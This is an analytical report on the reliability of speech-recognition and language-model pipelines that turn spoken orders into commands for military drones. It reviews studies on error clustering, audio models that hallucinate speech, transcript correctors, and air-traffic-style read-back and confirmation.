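The two studies used different requests, recognisers and scoring, so model size may not explain the whole difference from the 7.4 to 10.4 points in SpeechEvalX. But size clearly mattered on clean text within the Qwen3 family, where the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 26.6 per cent and the 32-billion version scored 70.7. A developer who shrinks the language model to fit inside a drone may lose more accuracy from doing so than from the recogniser's errors.

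Vague wording lowered scores even more. When Laskar and colleagues had language models rewrite the requests to be more ambiguous, Qwen3-Omni's score on text fell by 24.6 points. Training operators to give precise orders might therefore help as much as a better recogniser.

### How errors add up across an order

Whisper's word error rate in SpeechEvalX was 6.3 per cent. At that rate, if errors were independent, the 12-word order "Bravo two, move up to Line Amber but do not cross it" would have about a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.937¹²). If three of its words, "two", "Amber" and "not", are critical, the chance that at least one of them is wrong would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.937³).

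Real errors cluster in some recordings rather than occurring independently. In a sample from *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026), a recogniser had a word error rate of 20.3 per cent on 100 recordings that averaged 8.7 words. If the errors had been independent, about 14 recordings would have been error-free, but 53 were.

Errors cluster because the words in one recording share a speaker, a microphone and a background. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) grouped volunteers' recordings from the Common Voice collection by speaker, as far as the data allowed. With Whisper small, the median speaker had a WER of 6.4 per cent, while the worst 1 per cent of speakers had rates of about 32 per cent or more. Errors also cluster in recordings with echo. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), the 25 worst recordings all had a WER above 50 per cent, and most came from rooms with strong,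 long-lasting echoes. One wrong word can also lead to another, because many recognisers use the text so far to predict what follows.

The invented figures below show how clustering changes the calculation. In this example, 80 per cent of orders are given in good conditions and 20 per cent in bad ones, and the average WER is the same as before.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | All orders | If errors were independent |
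|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 2% | 23.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| At least one error in 12 words | 22% | 96% | 36% | 54% |
| At least one error in 3 critical words | 6% | 55% | 16% | 18% |

Clustering lowers the share of orders with any error by a third, but hardly changes the share with a wrong critical word. It also means that one operator may rarely have a problem while another, in a loud vehicle, has a critical error in more than half of their orders.

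The 18 per cent figure may be too low, because it is based on every word being equally hard to recognise. *You don't understand me!* (2024), a study of people talking to a robot in Swedish, reports that recognisers often get very short words wrong, and "two" and "not" are very short.

Clustered errors also make test results less certain than they look. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) compared two recognisers on recordings of meetings. The margin of error on the difference between them more than doubled when the analysis allowed for errors being related within each speaker's part of a meeting. An armed force would therefore learn more from testing a few orders from each of a hundred soldiers than from testing hundreds of orders from only five.

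### One corrupted order, step by step

Suppose the recogniser makes two errors in the order to Bravo two and writes "bravo too move up to line amber but do now cross it". A language model might interpret it as follows.

| Text | Likely interpretation | Values in the command |
|---|---|---|
| bravo too | No vehicle has this name, but Bravo 2 is on the list | vehicle = Bravo 2 |
| move up to line amber | Line Amber is on the map | action = move, place = Line Amber |
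| but do now cross it | The vehicle should cross the line at once | cross = yes, start = now |

The vehicle software then checks the command. Bravo 2 exists and can move, Line Amber is a known place, and "yes" is a permitted value for crossing. The software therefore plans a route over the line, although the operator wanted the vehicle to stop short of it.

The model handled both errors the same way, by choosing the most sensible reading of the text. This worked for "too" because the list of vehicles supplied the answer. For "now", it turned an awkward phrase into a smooth instruction. Anyone who saw only the structured command would have no reason to suspect either error.

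Because "but" usually introduces a contrast, a more careful model might prompt the operator to clarify the order. If the same model also received the recogniser's second choice, "but do not cross it", it would probably interpret the order correctly. If the operator had said only "Do not cross Line Amber" and the radio had cut off the first two words, neither clue would exist.

### Language models that correct transcripts

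Some developers have a language model correct the transcript before anything acts on it. This can fix errors, but the model may also change words that were right.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, counted the two effects separately:

fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + inserted words removed) / words spoken

An average can improve even when the corrector introduces errors into many transcripts that were already correct. The table shows the results when Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected other recognisers' output, with and without access to the recording.

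| Recordings | Fall in WER, text only | Correct transcripts broken, text only | Correct transcripts broken, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian, scientific | 0.69 points | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 0.48 points | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | −0.05 points | 13.8% | 6.9% |

When Gemini corrected its own earlier transcripts without the audio, it introduced errors into 13 to 32 per cent of the correct ones. These rates include changes that affected only spelling, and the real recordings yielded few error-free transcripts to test. The model's instructions also differed with and without audio, so the audio may not account for all of the improvement.

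In the medical recordings, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The recogniser had misheard "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol", and Gemini replaced that with "oxycontin", an opioid. The second change leaves the WER unchanged, since one wrong word replaced another, but "oxyconosol" would have made a pharmacist stop and check. In both cases Gemini substituted more familiar words. Recognisers already favour familiar words when the sound is weak, so a text-only corrector applies much the same bias again.

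Voxtral, an open model, rarely edited its own transcripts, so it did not over-correct them. When it corrected other recognisers' output using only the text, it still raised the word error rate slightly on all three sets of recordings.

Earlier evidence on correcting transcripts is mixed. Kudryavtsev and colleagues cite gains from correctors trained on lists of alternative transcripts, but report that simply asking a language model to fix a single transcript mostly makes it worse. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), corrections by GPT-4 did not improve Whisper's transcripts on average. They helped only when the researchers kept the successful corrections and discarded the rest, which requires knowing what the speaker said. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) proposes checking for errors before correcting anything and verifying the result afterwards.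 That should protect many correct transcripts, but without the audio, no check can detect that the speaker said "fifty" when the transcript reads "fifteen".

For orders, freely correcting the whole transcript looks like a bad idea. Matching unknown words to a short list of vehicles and actions is more promising, and a recent drone study tested this method.

### Spoken commands to drones

In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) used a speech synthesiser that imitated 11 accents to generate spoken commands for a group of drones. Whisper transcribed the commands, and a small language model called Rnj1 turned each transcript into one of 13 actions and one of nine targets, such as "drone two" or "team red". In one version, the model had rules for sound-alike errors and tried to map unknown words onto the permitted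 ones.

| Measure | Clean audio, no rules | Clean audio, with rules | Noisy audio, no rules | Noisy audio, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action and target both right | 50.6% | 70.5% | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Rate of wrongly executed critical commands | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The rules repaired some remarkable errors, such as "Sophie" for "show feed", but they could do little when Whisper transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". "Zoom" was by far the least reliable action, while "altitude", a longer and more distinctive word, was almost always right even in noise. Choosing better command words may be the easiest improvement.

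These rates probably overstate how often a real system would fail. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand. The researchers also deliberately left the target out of about 15 per cent of commands and changed about 5 per cent of harmless actions into critical ones such as "abort". Still, getting three commands in ten wrong on clean audio is a poor result for such a small set of actions.

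A further weakness is that the language model's confidence score measures how well the text fits the list of commands, rather than how likely the operator was to have said it. The model scores each command and must lower the score by at least 0.1 if it corrected a word, so that the system may ask the operator before acting. "Drone too" therefore lowers the score, although it almost certainly means "drone two". If Whisper writes "drone three" when the operator said "drone two", the model has nothing to correct and the score stays high.

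For *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026) recorded real speech from 29 pairs of French students. In each pair, one student gave spoken directions and the other flew a small drone. On 250 clear commands, such as "Avance" ("Forward"), a program that classifies text got 96 per cent right from transcripts made by hand but 79 per cent from Whisper's, even though Whisper's word error rate was only 6.64 per cent.

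Henry and colleagues attribute the cascade's poor result more to its design than to transcription errors. That is hard to accept, because the classifier also had only text to work with in the test that produced the 96 per cent figure. A likelier explanation is that many commands were only a word or two long. One error can destroy such a command while adding very little to a WER calculated over the whole collection.

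Other tests provide much less evidence. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) reports that all 20 commands succeeded, but they were recorded in silence. With so few commands, the true failure rate could still be about 14 per cent. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) notes that developers still test this kind of drone control mostly in controlled or simulated settings.

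### Is translation a limited role?

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI's technology in the Orchestrator challenge would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls this role "limited and indirect" but also treats the project as a possible source of future harm.

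There is a good case for the limit. In a design like that of Ameri and colleagues, the language model can choose only from a fixed list of actions and targets, so it cannot invent a manoeuvre. Conventional software plans the flight, and engineers can test that software by ordinary methods. If a language model steered the drones itself, it would make many more decisions, each with a chance of error. Several defence officials apparently share this view. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that they wanted generative AI to translate commands but not to control how drones behave.

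The objection is that the translation determines what the drones do. If the command contains the wrong place, even reliable planning software will send the vehicle there. The models in SpeechEvalX also only translated, turning each request into one structured call, and Qwen still got more than a sixth of the calls wrong with perfect transcripts.

When an order leaves something unspecified, translating it also involves decisions. Ameri and colleagues found that their model confused "suspend", which makes a drone hover, with "abort", which makes it return or land. An operator who says "stop what you are doing" could mean either. Krishnan and Ting describe language models as turning ambiguous intent into structured plans or code, which involves much more than substituting words. The table shows how this applies to some orders, including two from the Orchestrator guidance.

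| Order | What the words leave open |
|---|---|
| Bravo two, hold at Line Amber until fourteen fifty | Almost nothing |
| Stop what you are doing | Whether to hover, return or land |
| Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left | Spacing, speed and which boat leads |
| Hold position unless a threat crosses Line Bravo | What counts as a threat, and what to do if one crosses |

The last order would matter most in combat. According to The Decoder, later phases of the challenge include finding targets and eventually attacking them. If the same translation step is still used in those phases, a model with no authority over targets could still write the command that defines a threat.

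Calling the model's role "limited" therefore describes its authority fairly, but not the harm its mistakes could do. In practice, how limited the role is depends on who fills the gaps in the right-hand column. If commanders approve fixed defaults in advance, and the software rejects any order the defaults don't cover, the model does little more than translate. If the model chooses the spacing or defines the threat, it is making part of the plan.

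Developers could measure this by counting the values in each command that come neither from the operator's words nor from an approved default. The count would not detect mishearing, though. If the recognizer writes "fifteen" instead of "fifty", every value in the command still comes from the transcript, but the vehicle leaves Line Amber 35 minutes early.

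## Models that take the audio directly

A direct-audio model is a language model that takes sound as input and writes the structured command. It works without a separate recogniser that must first choose between "fifty" and "fifteen" and then pass a transcript to a second program.

### How sound enters a language model

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and does all its later calculations on these vectors. A direct-audio model makes the same kind of vectors from sound. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an audio encoder turns the recording into acoustic features and an adapter converts those into vectors that the language model can use. Some models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, have an encoder derived from Whisper's.

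The sound vectors take the transcript's place in the prompt, between the list of vehicles and the instruction to write a command. Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second, so a four-second order yields 200, although many models merge neighbouring ones. A transcript of the order might need only a dozen tokens. The extra vectors can preserve stress, background voices and signs that two words fit the sound almost equally well.

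Suppose, as an invented example, that at 14:20 a machine is ordered to "hold at Line Amber until fourteen fifty", but noise blurs the last word and "fifteen" fits the sound slightly better than "fifty". A recogniser writes "fifteen". A model that takes the audio directly has both the sound and the current time, so it can in effect multiply a score for how well each word fits the sound by a score for how likely that word is given the time. The second score could favour "fifty", because 14:15 has already passed.

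| Ending | Fit to the sound | Plausibility at 14:20 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| fifty | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The model chooses "fifty" because 14:15 has already passed. At 14:00 both endings would be plausible, and it would probably make the same mistake as the recogniser. Real models don't calculate this explicitly, and their training may not teach them to use context this well. Context that strongly favours a different order could also lead a model to misinterpret an unusual one, even if the operator spoke clearly.

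Removing the transcript does not repair audio that was damaged before the system received it. If the radio drops "Do not", both designs receive "Cross Line Amber". Mishearing and invention can still happen, but they happen inside the language model, where they are harder to detect. A full language model is even better than Whisper's decoder at writing fluent text that relies little on the audio.

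Some direct-audio models may also build a rough transcript internally. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) converted the internal values of one such model, Ultravox, into text. At the last layer tested, 34 per cent of the resulting tokens appeared in the correct transcript. When Billa erased the part of these values that predicts text, accuracy fell to almost zero on all five tasks. This drop is limited evidence that the model relies on an internal transcript, because the erasure probably stopped it from giving valid answers at all. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent on two of the tasks, which had only two possible answers.

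### The Korean question-answering study

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, compared the two designs on 1,500 questions about written passages. A speech synthesiser read the questions in a single Korean voice, and the researchers added noise at seven levels. The cascade combined Whisper large-v3 with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The direct-audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, is built on nearly the same language model. The table shows how often each system's answer exactly matched the reference.

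| Speech | Cascade | Direct audio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.3% | 76.1% | 3.8 points |
| 10 dB | 71.5% | 76.5% | 5.0 points |
| 0 dB | 67.8% | 72.5% | 4.7 points |
| −5 dB | 59.0% | 65.2% | 6.2 points |
| −10 dB | 45.6% | 55.5% | 9.9 points |

Transcription errors cannot explain the whole gap. With perfect text instead of a transcript, the cascade's language model scored 72.9 per cent, still below the direct-audio model's 76.1 per cent on clean speech, so the direct-audio model seems to be better at answering these questions in general. Subtracting the 3.8-point gap on clean speech leaves it an advantage of about 1 point at 0 dB and 6 points at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

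The study does show that a better language model cannot easily recover information the recogniser has lost. In one example, a transcription error turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first dynasty". At −10 dB, four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored only 63 to 71 per cent as high as they had with perfect text, measured by partial overlap with the correct answer. Warning them that the transcript might contain errors made almost no difference to the scores of the two larger models and lowered those of the other two.

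Jung and Choi left out every question containing digits, so their results say nothing about grid references or times.

### Right action, wrong value

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, tested a task closer to a military order, turning a spoken request into an action with its values. Both studies used the same family of models and involved Jung and Choi, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The researchers trained each system on written requests, then tested it on speech mixed with background voices. At 5 dB, the speech had about three times the power of those voices.

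| What the system had to get right | Cascade, 3B | Direct, 3B | Cascade, 7B | Direct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete smart-home command | 82.47 | 85.26 | 82.86 | 87.82 |
| Function call with all its values | 72.59 | 75.30 | 73.60 | 76.82 |
| Action only | 49.90 | 57.43 | 50.69 | 59.47 |
| Values only | 39.04 | 38.78 | 39.63 | 42.29 |

The first three rows show the percentage correct. The last row, measured on the same recordings as the third, is a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and wrong values. Direct audio improved the choice of action by about 8 points, but improved the values by less than 3 points in the larger model and not at all in the smaller one.

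In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade tried to deactivate "feet", while the direct-audio model correctly lowered the heat. In another, someone asked for "some rap music". Whisper transcribed this perfectly and the cascade played rap, but the smaller direct-audio model chose the right action, playing music, with the wrong genre, "rock".

"Rap" and "rock" start with the same sound and are both kinds of music, so the model's answer was close in sound and in meaning. A close answer is no help with a grid reference, a time or a call sign, and a format check would accept the wrong value in each case. In a six-figure grid reference, changing one digit by one moves the point by 100 metres, 1 kilometre or 10 kilometres, depending on the digit.

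Both designs were less accurate on exact values with clean speech than with perfect text. The 7B cascade's score for values fell from 84 to 60, and the direct-audio model's fell from 83 to 65. Their accuracy on actions fell by only 9 and 6 points, respectively. Errors in numbers and names caused much of the damage in SpeechEvalX, and direct audio alone is probably not enough for orders full of them.

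### Conflicting results in noise

By contrast, Billa's comparison of four direct-audio models with cascades found that noise harmed the direct-audio models more. With background voices as loud as the speaker (0 dB), a cascade using Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 per cent accuracy across three tasks. On two of those tasks, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions, the direct-audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly better than the cascade at judging sentiment in clean speech but clearly worse in noise.

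Both Billa and the Korean researchers used Whisper large-v3, so a weak recogniser does not explain the disagreement. The direct-audio models and the tasks differed, and Billa did not test Qwen2.5-Omni. A buyer can't infer from either result how another model would behave.

The result of the comparison can also depend on the quality of the recogniser. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested systems on locating an object in an aerial or satellite image from a spoken description.

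| System | Objects located correctly |
|---|---|
| Cascade with a weak recogniser | 53.0% |
| Best direct-audio model | 72.0% |
| Cascade with a strong recogniser | 80.8% |
| Perfect text | 81.0% |

The strong recogniser was trained on speech of the same kind as the test, and the cascade that used it did almost as well as one given perfect text. An armed force that trains a recogniser on its own radio traffic might therefore gain little from switching to a model that takes the audio directly, while one that buys a general recogniser might gain a lot.

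Henry and colleagues also tested a small program that classifies sound directly into intents, without a language model, on the French drone commands described earlier. It got 93 per cent of the clear commands right, compared with 79 per cent for the cascade, and took 7 milliseconds instead of 202. Its confidence scores also helped to flag errors, with a median of 0.81 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. Such a classifier would suit fixed commands such as "stop" or "return to base" but could not handle an arbitrary grid reference.

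None of these studies used a military radio, a vocoder or the noise of an armoured vehicle. Encoders trained mostly on ordinary recordings could fail on vocoder speech, regardless of which program processes their output.

### When nobody is speaking

In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven direct-audio models what the speaker said in recordings that contained no speech. The table gives each model's reply to one such recording and its score on all 192 such questions.

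| Model version | Reply to one recording | Scored as correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio-Preview | A sentence about a crisis in higher education | 6.04% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | "She asked if I had seen the movie." | 2.14% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B-Instruct | "Thank you for watching!" | 2.62% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | "and subscribe for more videos!" | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | "Kids are talking by the door." | 0.00% |
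| Qwen-Audio-Chat | A sentence about logic in the data | 1.86% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Omni | An offer to help with a question about the weather | 0.11% |
| Pengi | "static" | 0.00% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | "I don't know." | 8.40% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | "There is white noise." | 1.56% |
| LLaMA-Omni2-7B | An apology for having no access to the recording | 99.93% |

Six models each invented a sentence and attributed it to a speaker. Two of those sentences were video sign-offs of the kind that Whisper invents. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Omni responded to a request that nobody had made, which is arguably a worse error for a vehicle.

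The scores are a poor measure of how often the models invent speech. LLaMA-Omni2 appears to have earned its near-perfect score by answering that it had no recording, while Pengi scored zero although "static" is a reasonable description of noise. The question also implies that somebody spoke. But an instruction to "turn the operator's order into a command" implies the same, so developers should give the model an explicit option to report that there was no order.

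These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. Soi and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash and found unsupported claims in 36.5 per cent of its answers. That figure is not comparable with the older models' results, because they designed every question to mislead, and half the questions asked about facts that no recording could reveal.

### Using more than the words

A model with access to the sound could in principle respond to a second voice or a frightened whisper. Mangla (2026) tested this in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* by keeping a caller's words the same and changing only the sound, in ways that changed the correct action. The recordings were mostly synthetic. Of the 23 direct-audio systems that could also take text, only 11 changed their actions in response to the sound more than a cascade did.

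The systems often detected a sound but did not act on it. In one test, a caller agreed to a power disconnection while a medical monitor beeped in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked about it, but three still scheduled the disconnection. The systems did much better when their instructions contained a rule for the situation. A military developer would probably need to write such rules, for example that the software must query an order if a second voice contradicts it.

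### The missing transcript

In a cascade, the transcript is exactly what the language model received. If Bravo two leaves Line Amber early, a transcript that reads "fifteen" shows that the recogniser made the error, while one that reads "fifty" shows that the language model did. With a direct-audio model, an investigator has only the recording and the command.

Developers can produce a transcript as well, but it may not match what the model acted on. OpenAI's Realtime models take audio directly while a separate recogniser writes the transcript, which OpenAI tells users to treat as a "rough guide". In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" although the model correctly interpreted the phrase as "auto accident". A correct transcript of an order that the model misinterpreted would be more dangerous,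 because an operator could read "until fourteen fifty" on the screen and approve the order while the command contained 14:15.

OpenAI's alternative is to ask the same model for a transcript in a second request. This should reduce mismatches, but the model processes the audio again under different instructions and may choose differently between two almost equally likely interpretations. Asking the model to explain its answer is no more reliable. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found that two models' written reasoning generally agreed with their answers but often not with the audio.

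A developer could make the model write a transcript before the command, in a single response. The transcript would then influence the command, though the model could still depart from it. Another option is a hybrid like the system in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), which converses through a speech model but sends a transcript to a text model to choose the action. This brings back both the checkable text and the recogniser's errors, so a buyer should ask what the part that writes the command receives.

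The encoder's output may give a better warning of transcription errors than anything the model writes. Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, found that Qwen2-Audio usually predicted its transcript would be reliable, even when it contained many errors. They trained a small classifier on the encoder's output to sort recordings into four levels of expected word error rate. It chose the right level 82.6 per cent of the time, and 79.6 per cent on unfamiliar voices and noise. A system could use this classifier to decide when to ask the operator to repeat an order before producing any command, although the classifier cannot identify which word is doubtful.

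### Running both designs

A system could run a cascade and a direct-audio model on the same recording and compare their commands. If one gives 14:15 and the other 14:50, the mismatch shows that there is an error but not which time is correct.

How well this works depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose each gives a wrong command for 50 of every 1,000 orders, and that whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong command.

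| Share of errors in common | Wrong commands that pass | Orders the software queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 2 or 3 | 95 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

Billa found that when Ultravox and a cascade with the same language model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time on news topics and 85 per cent on common-sense questions. Some of that agreement is chance, because there were only four or five possible answers, and two systems would be less likely to choose the same wrong grid reference. In most of the shared errors on news topics, the transcript was correct, so the language model was at fault. The two designs should therefore use different language models, and preferably encoders that do not both come from Whisper.

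Ordinary software should also do the comparison. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models a recording and a transcript with one detail changed, such as a number or a "not", and told them to answer from the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the false text in 16.6 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2 per cent, although both understood the recordings well when given only the audio. Showing the cascade's transcript to the direct-audio model would therefore make it more likely to repeat the cascade's mistake.

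Running both takes more memory. Two 7-billion-parameter language models and a large Whisper model together need nearly 8 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

The vehicle does not always have to stop when the two designs disagree. Missing an "abort" does far more harm than obeying a false one, so the software could act on an "abort" from either design. For "advance", it should require both designs to agree on the action and on every value.

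## Read-back and confirmation before a machine acts

In read-back, the receiver repeats the order, and the sender compares the repetition with what they intended and corrects any difference. This can catch an error even when two recognition systems output the same wrong time, because the sender knows which time they meant.

Air traffic controllers and pilots use read-back all day. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Kennedy airport in New York. The controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left", and the pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the instruction, the pilot made the same mistake, and only the third attempt worked.

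Read-back can fail in several ways. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, analysed 386 incident reports. In 47 per cent of the errors, the pilot read the instruction back incorrectly and the controller did not notice. In 25 per cent there was no read-back. Another 18 per cent were mostly cases in which the controller gave the wrong instruction and did not notice the mistake when the pilot repeated it accurately. People usually file these reports after something has gone wrong, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic.

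### How often listeners miss an error

Recordings of ordinary traffic give better rates. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues coded ten hours of radio from June 2016 in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (2017). Pilots made nine read-back errors in response to 1,169 instructions, and controllers missed two of those errors. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix analysed 51 hours of radio from 2006 in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (2009).

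| Traffic | Read-back errors | Errors the controller missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising aircraft, 1993 study | 0.76% of instructions | 11% | Lennertz and colleagues |
| Cruising aircraft, 2016 | 0.77% of instructions | 22% | Lennertz and colleagues |
| Cruising aircraft, 2006 | 4.0% of pilot responses | Not given | Prinzo and colleagues |
| Airport towers, 1990s | 1% or less | 40% | Chen and colleagues |
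| Arrivals and departures, later study | 6% | 92% | Chen and colleagues |

The studies scored errors differently, which may explain much of the spread in their results. The samples are also small. With two misses out of nine, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent.

The last numerical column matters more for a machine. A pilot repeats an instruction from memory, but software can generate its read-back from the stored command, so the repetition should match what the vehicle will do. The weak point is the operator, who may not notice that the read-back is wrong. If 50 of every 1,000 commands are wrong and the operator misses 11 to 40 per cent of them, 6 to 20 wrong commands get through. If the operator misses 92 per cent, 46 get through.

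### The special operations specification

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) included confirmation in its requirements for voice control in July 2022. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Voice Control at the Edge* (2022) asks a contractor for four prototype kits that let an operator control a small drone and its sensors. The operator should preferably speak through the push-to-talk radio microphones that units already have, and should not have to learn scripted commands.

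| Requirement | Minimum | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Gunshots, artillery and vehicles | The same noise, including underground |
| Processing | Offline, with no distant server | The same |
| Actions the drone can carry out | 20 | 100 |
| Feedback to the operator | Text that confirms receipt, reports misunderstood input and suggests missing or incorrect input; the display identifies the drone | The same, with an audible response |
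| Several orders at once | Accept them | Let the operator change them on the fly |
| Delay before the drone begins to act | Under 3 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

The document requires the system to relay control "accurately" in noise, but it sets no limit on word errors or wrong commands. A contractor could meet every number in the table with a system that often misheard the operator. The three planned user evaluations might reveal this, but the document does not define how many errors would count as failure.

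Confirming receipt is also a weaker check than asking for approval. The specification does not require the drone to wait for the operator's answer, and it lets each operator customise the notifications.

### The delay limit

A full spoken read-back would usually exceed the 3-second limit if the drone had to wait for it. Cardosi and colleagues give 156 words per minute as a normal speaking rate. At that rate, the nine-word order to Bravo two takes about 3.5 seconds to repeat. A small language model on a portable computer might need 1.5 seconds to write the command, and the operator might need another second to say "confirm". The total would be about 6 seconds, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover about 90 metres in that time.

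Faster speech saves less than a second and makes the read-back harder to follow. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots misrepeated or asked to hear again 5 per cent of complex instructions when the controller spoke at 156 words per minute, and 12 per cent at 210 words per minute.

Text appears faster, but the operator has to look at a screen, which removes part of the reason for using voice. The 0.1-second goal is shorter than a spoken syllable and rules out human approval unless the time spent waiting for it is excluded. The specification does not address this.

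A drone could instead start at once and read the order back as it moves, leaving the operator to cancel a mistake. This seems reasonable for a camera change or a short movement in open air, but it would be a poor procedure for crossing a line into enemy fire, where the danger may come in the first few seconds. A single delay limit for every order therefore makes little sense. SOCOM could have set a short limit for "stop" and a longer one for orders that need approval.

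### What the machine should repeat

A system can show the operator the transcript, the structured command or the planned action on a map. Each reveals different errors.

| Error | Transcript | Structured command | Planned action on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fifty" becomes "fifteen" | Visible | Visible as "until 14:15" | Hidden unless the map shows times |
| "Do not cross Line Amber" loses "not" | Visible, but a missing short word is easy to overlook | Visible as "action = cross" | Obvious, because the route crosses the line |
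| Engine noise becomes "return to base" | Visible if the operator is looking | Visible if the operator is looking | A new route appears |
| The system deletes a whole order | Nothing to show | Nothing to show | The old plan stays on the map |
| The transcript is right but the command is wrong | Hidden | Visible | Visible if it changes the route |

Reading back only the transcript is the weakest form of confirmation, because a machine can transcribe an order perfectly and still get the command wrong. Repeating someone's words also doesn't prove that the receiver understood them. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, in which a message about departure order was mistaken for permission to enter the runway. Stating the intended action, such as "entering the runway", is more likely to reveal such a mistake.

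A map is the best way to confirm places and routes. A wrong digit in a grid reference may look unremarkable as text, but on a map the operator can see that the destination is on the wrong side of a river. Heights and times are harder to see on a map, so the operator needs those in words as well. A good default would be to show the route and read out the action and its values.

Ordinary software should assemble the read-back from the command, using a fixed template. A language model paraphrasing the command could leave out a condition or make an odd value sound normal. The read-back should also pronounce digits separately, because an operator in a loud vehicle can confuse "fifteen" and "fifty" as easily as a recogniser can.

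A read-back should also label its numbers. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that pilots say "climbing to 230" instead of "Roger, 230", because a bare number could be a height, a heading or a speed. Leaving out one word can also change a route, as it did when a pilot described in AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* dropped "two" from "HURCN TWO", the name of a departure procedure. HURCN alone is a point on the map, so the read-back described a direct flight to that point, without the procedure's turns and height limits.

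Controllers accept many minor differences between an instruction and its read-back. In 150 exchanges that Chen and colleagues examined, pilots changed the order of items and regularly omitted "left" or "right" from taxi instructions, and the controllers did not object. Controllers can rely on the pilot having an airport map. Software does not need these shortcuts and can include every value in every read-back.

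### Orders that disappear

Read-back reveals a deleted order only if the sender notices that no reply has come. If a speech detector discards a faint "abort", for example, the vehicle has no command to repeat and continues as before.

Spoken instructions regularly go unanswered between people too. Lennertz and colleagues found that controllers had to repeat 5.5 per cent of the transmissions that contained instructions because the pilot did not answer promptly. In the 2006 recordings, Prinzo and colleagues found that pilots never acknowledged just over 3 per cent of transmissions. Controllers notice many of these missing replies because they expect an answer every time. A soldier who is under fire, or has switched off routine notifications, may not notice that a machine has failed to reply.

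The operator's radio registers when someone presses the transmit button, so software on the operator's side could start a timer and sound an alarm if no read-back arrives within, say, four seconds. The timer has to run on the operator's equipment because a vehicle that never detected an order would not start it. If the vehicle received sound but found no order in it, it should reply "no order understood", as SOCOM's requirement to report misunderstood input implies. Accidental button presses would trigger some of these messages, but that is tolerable if the messages are short.

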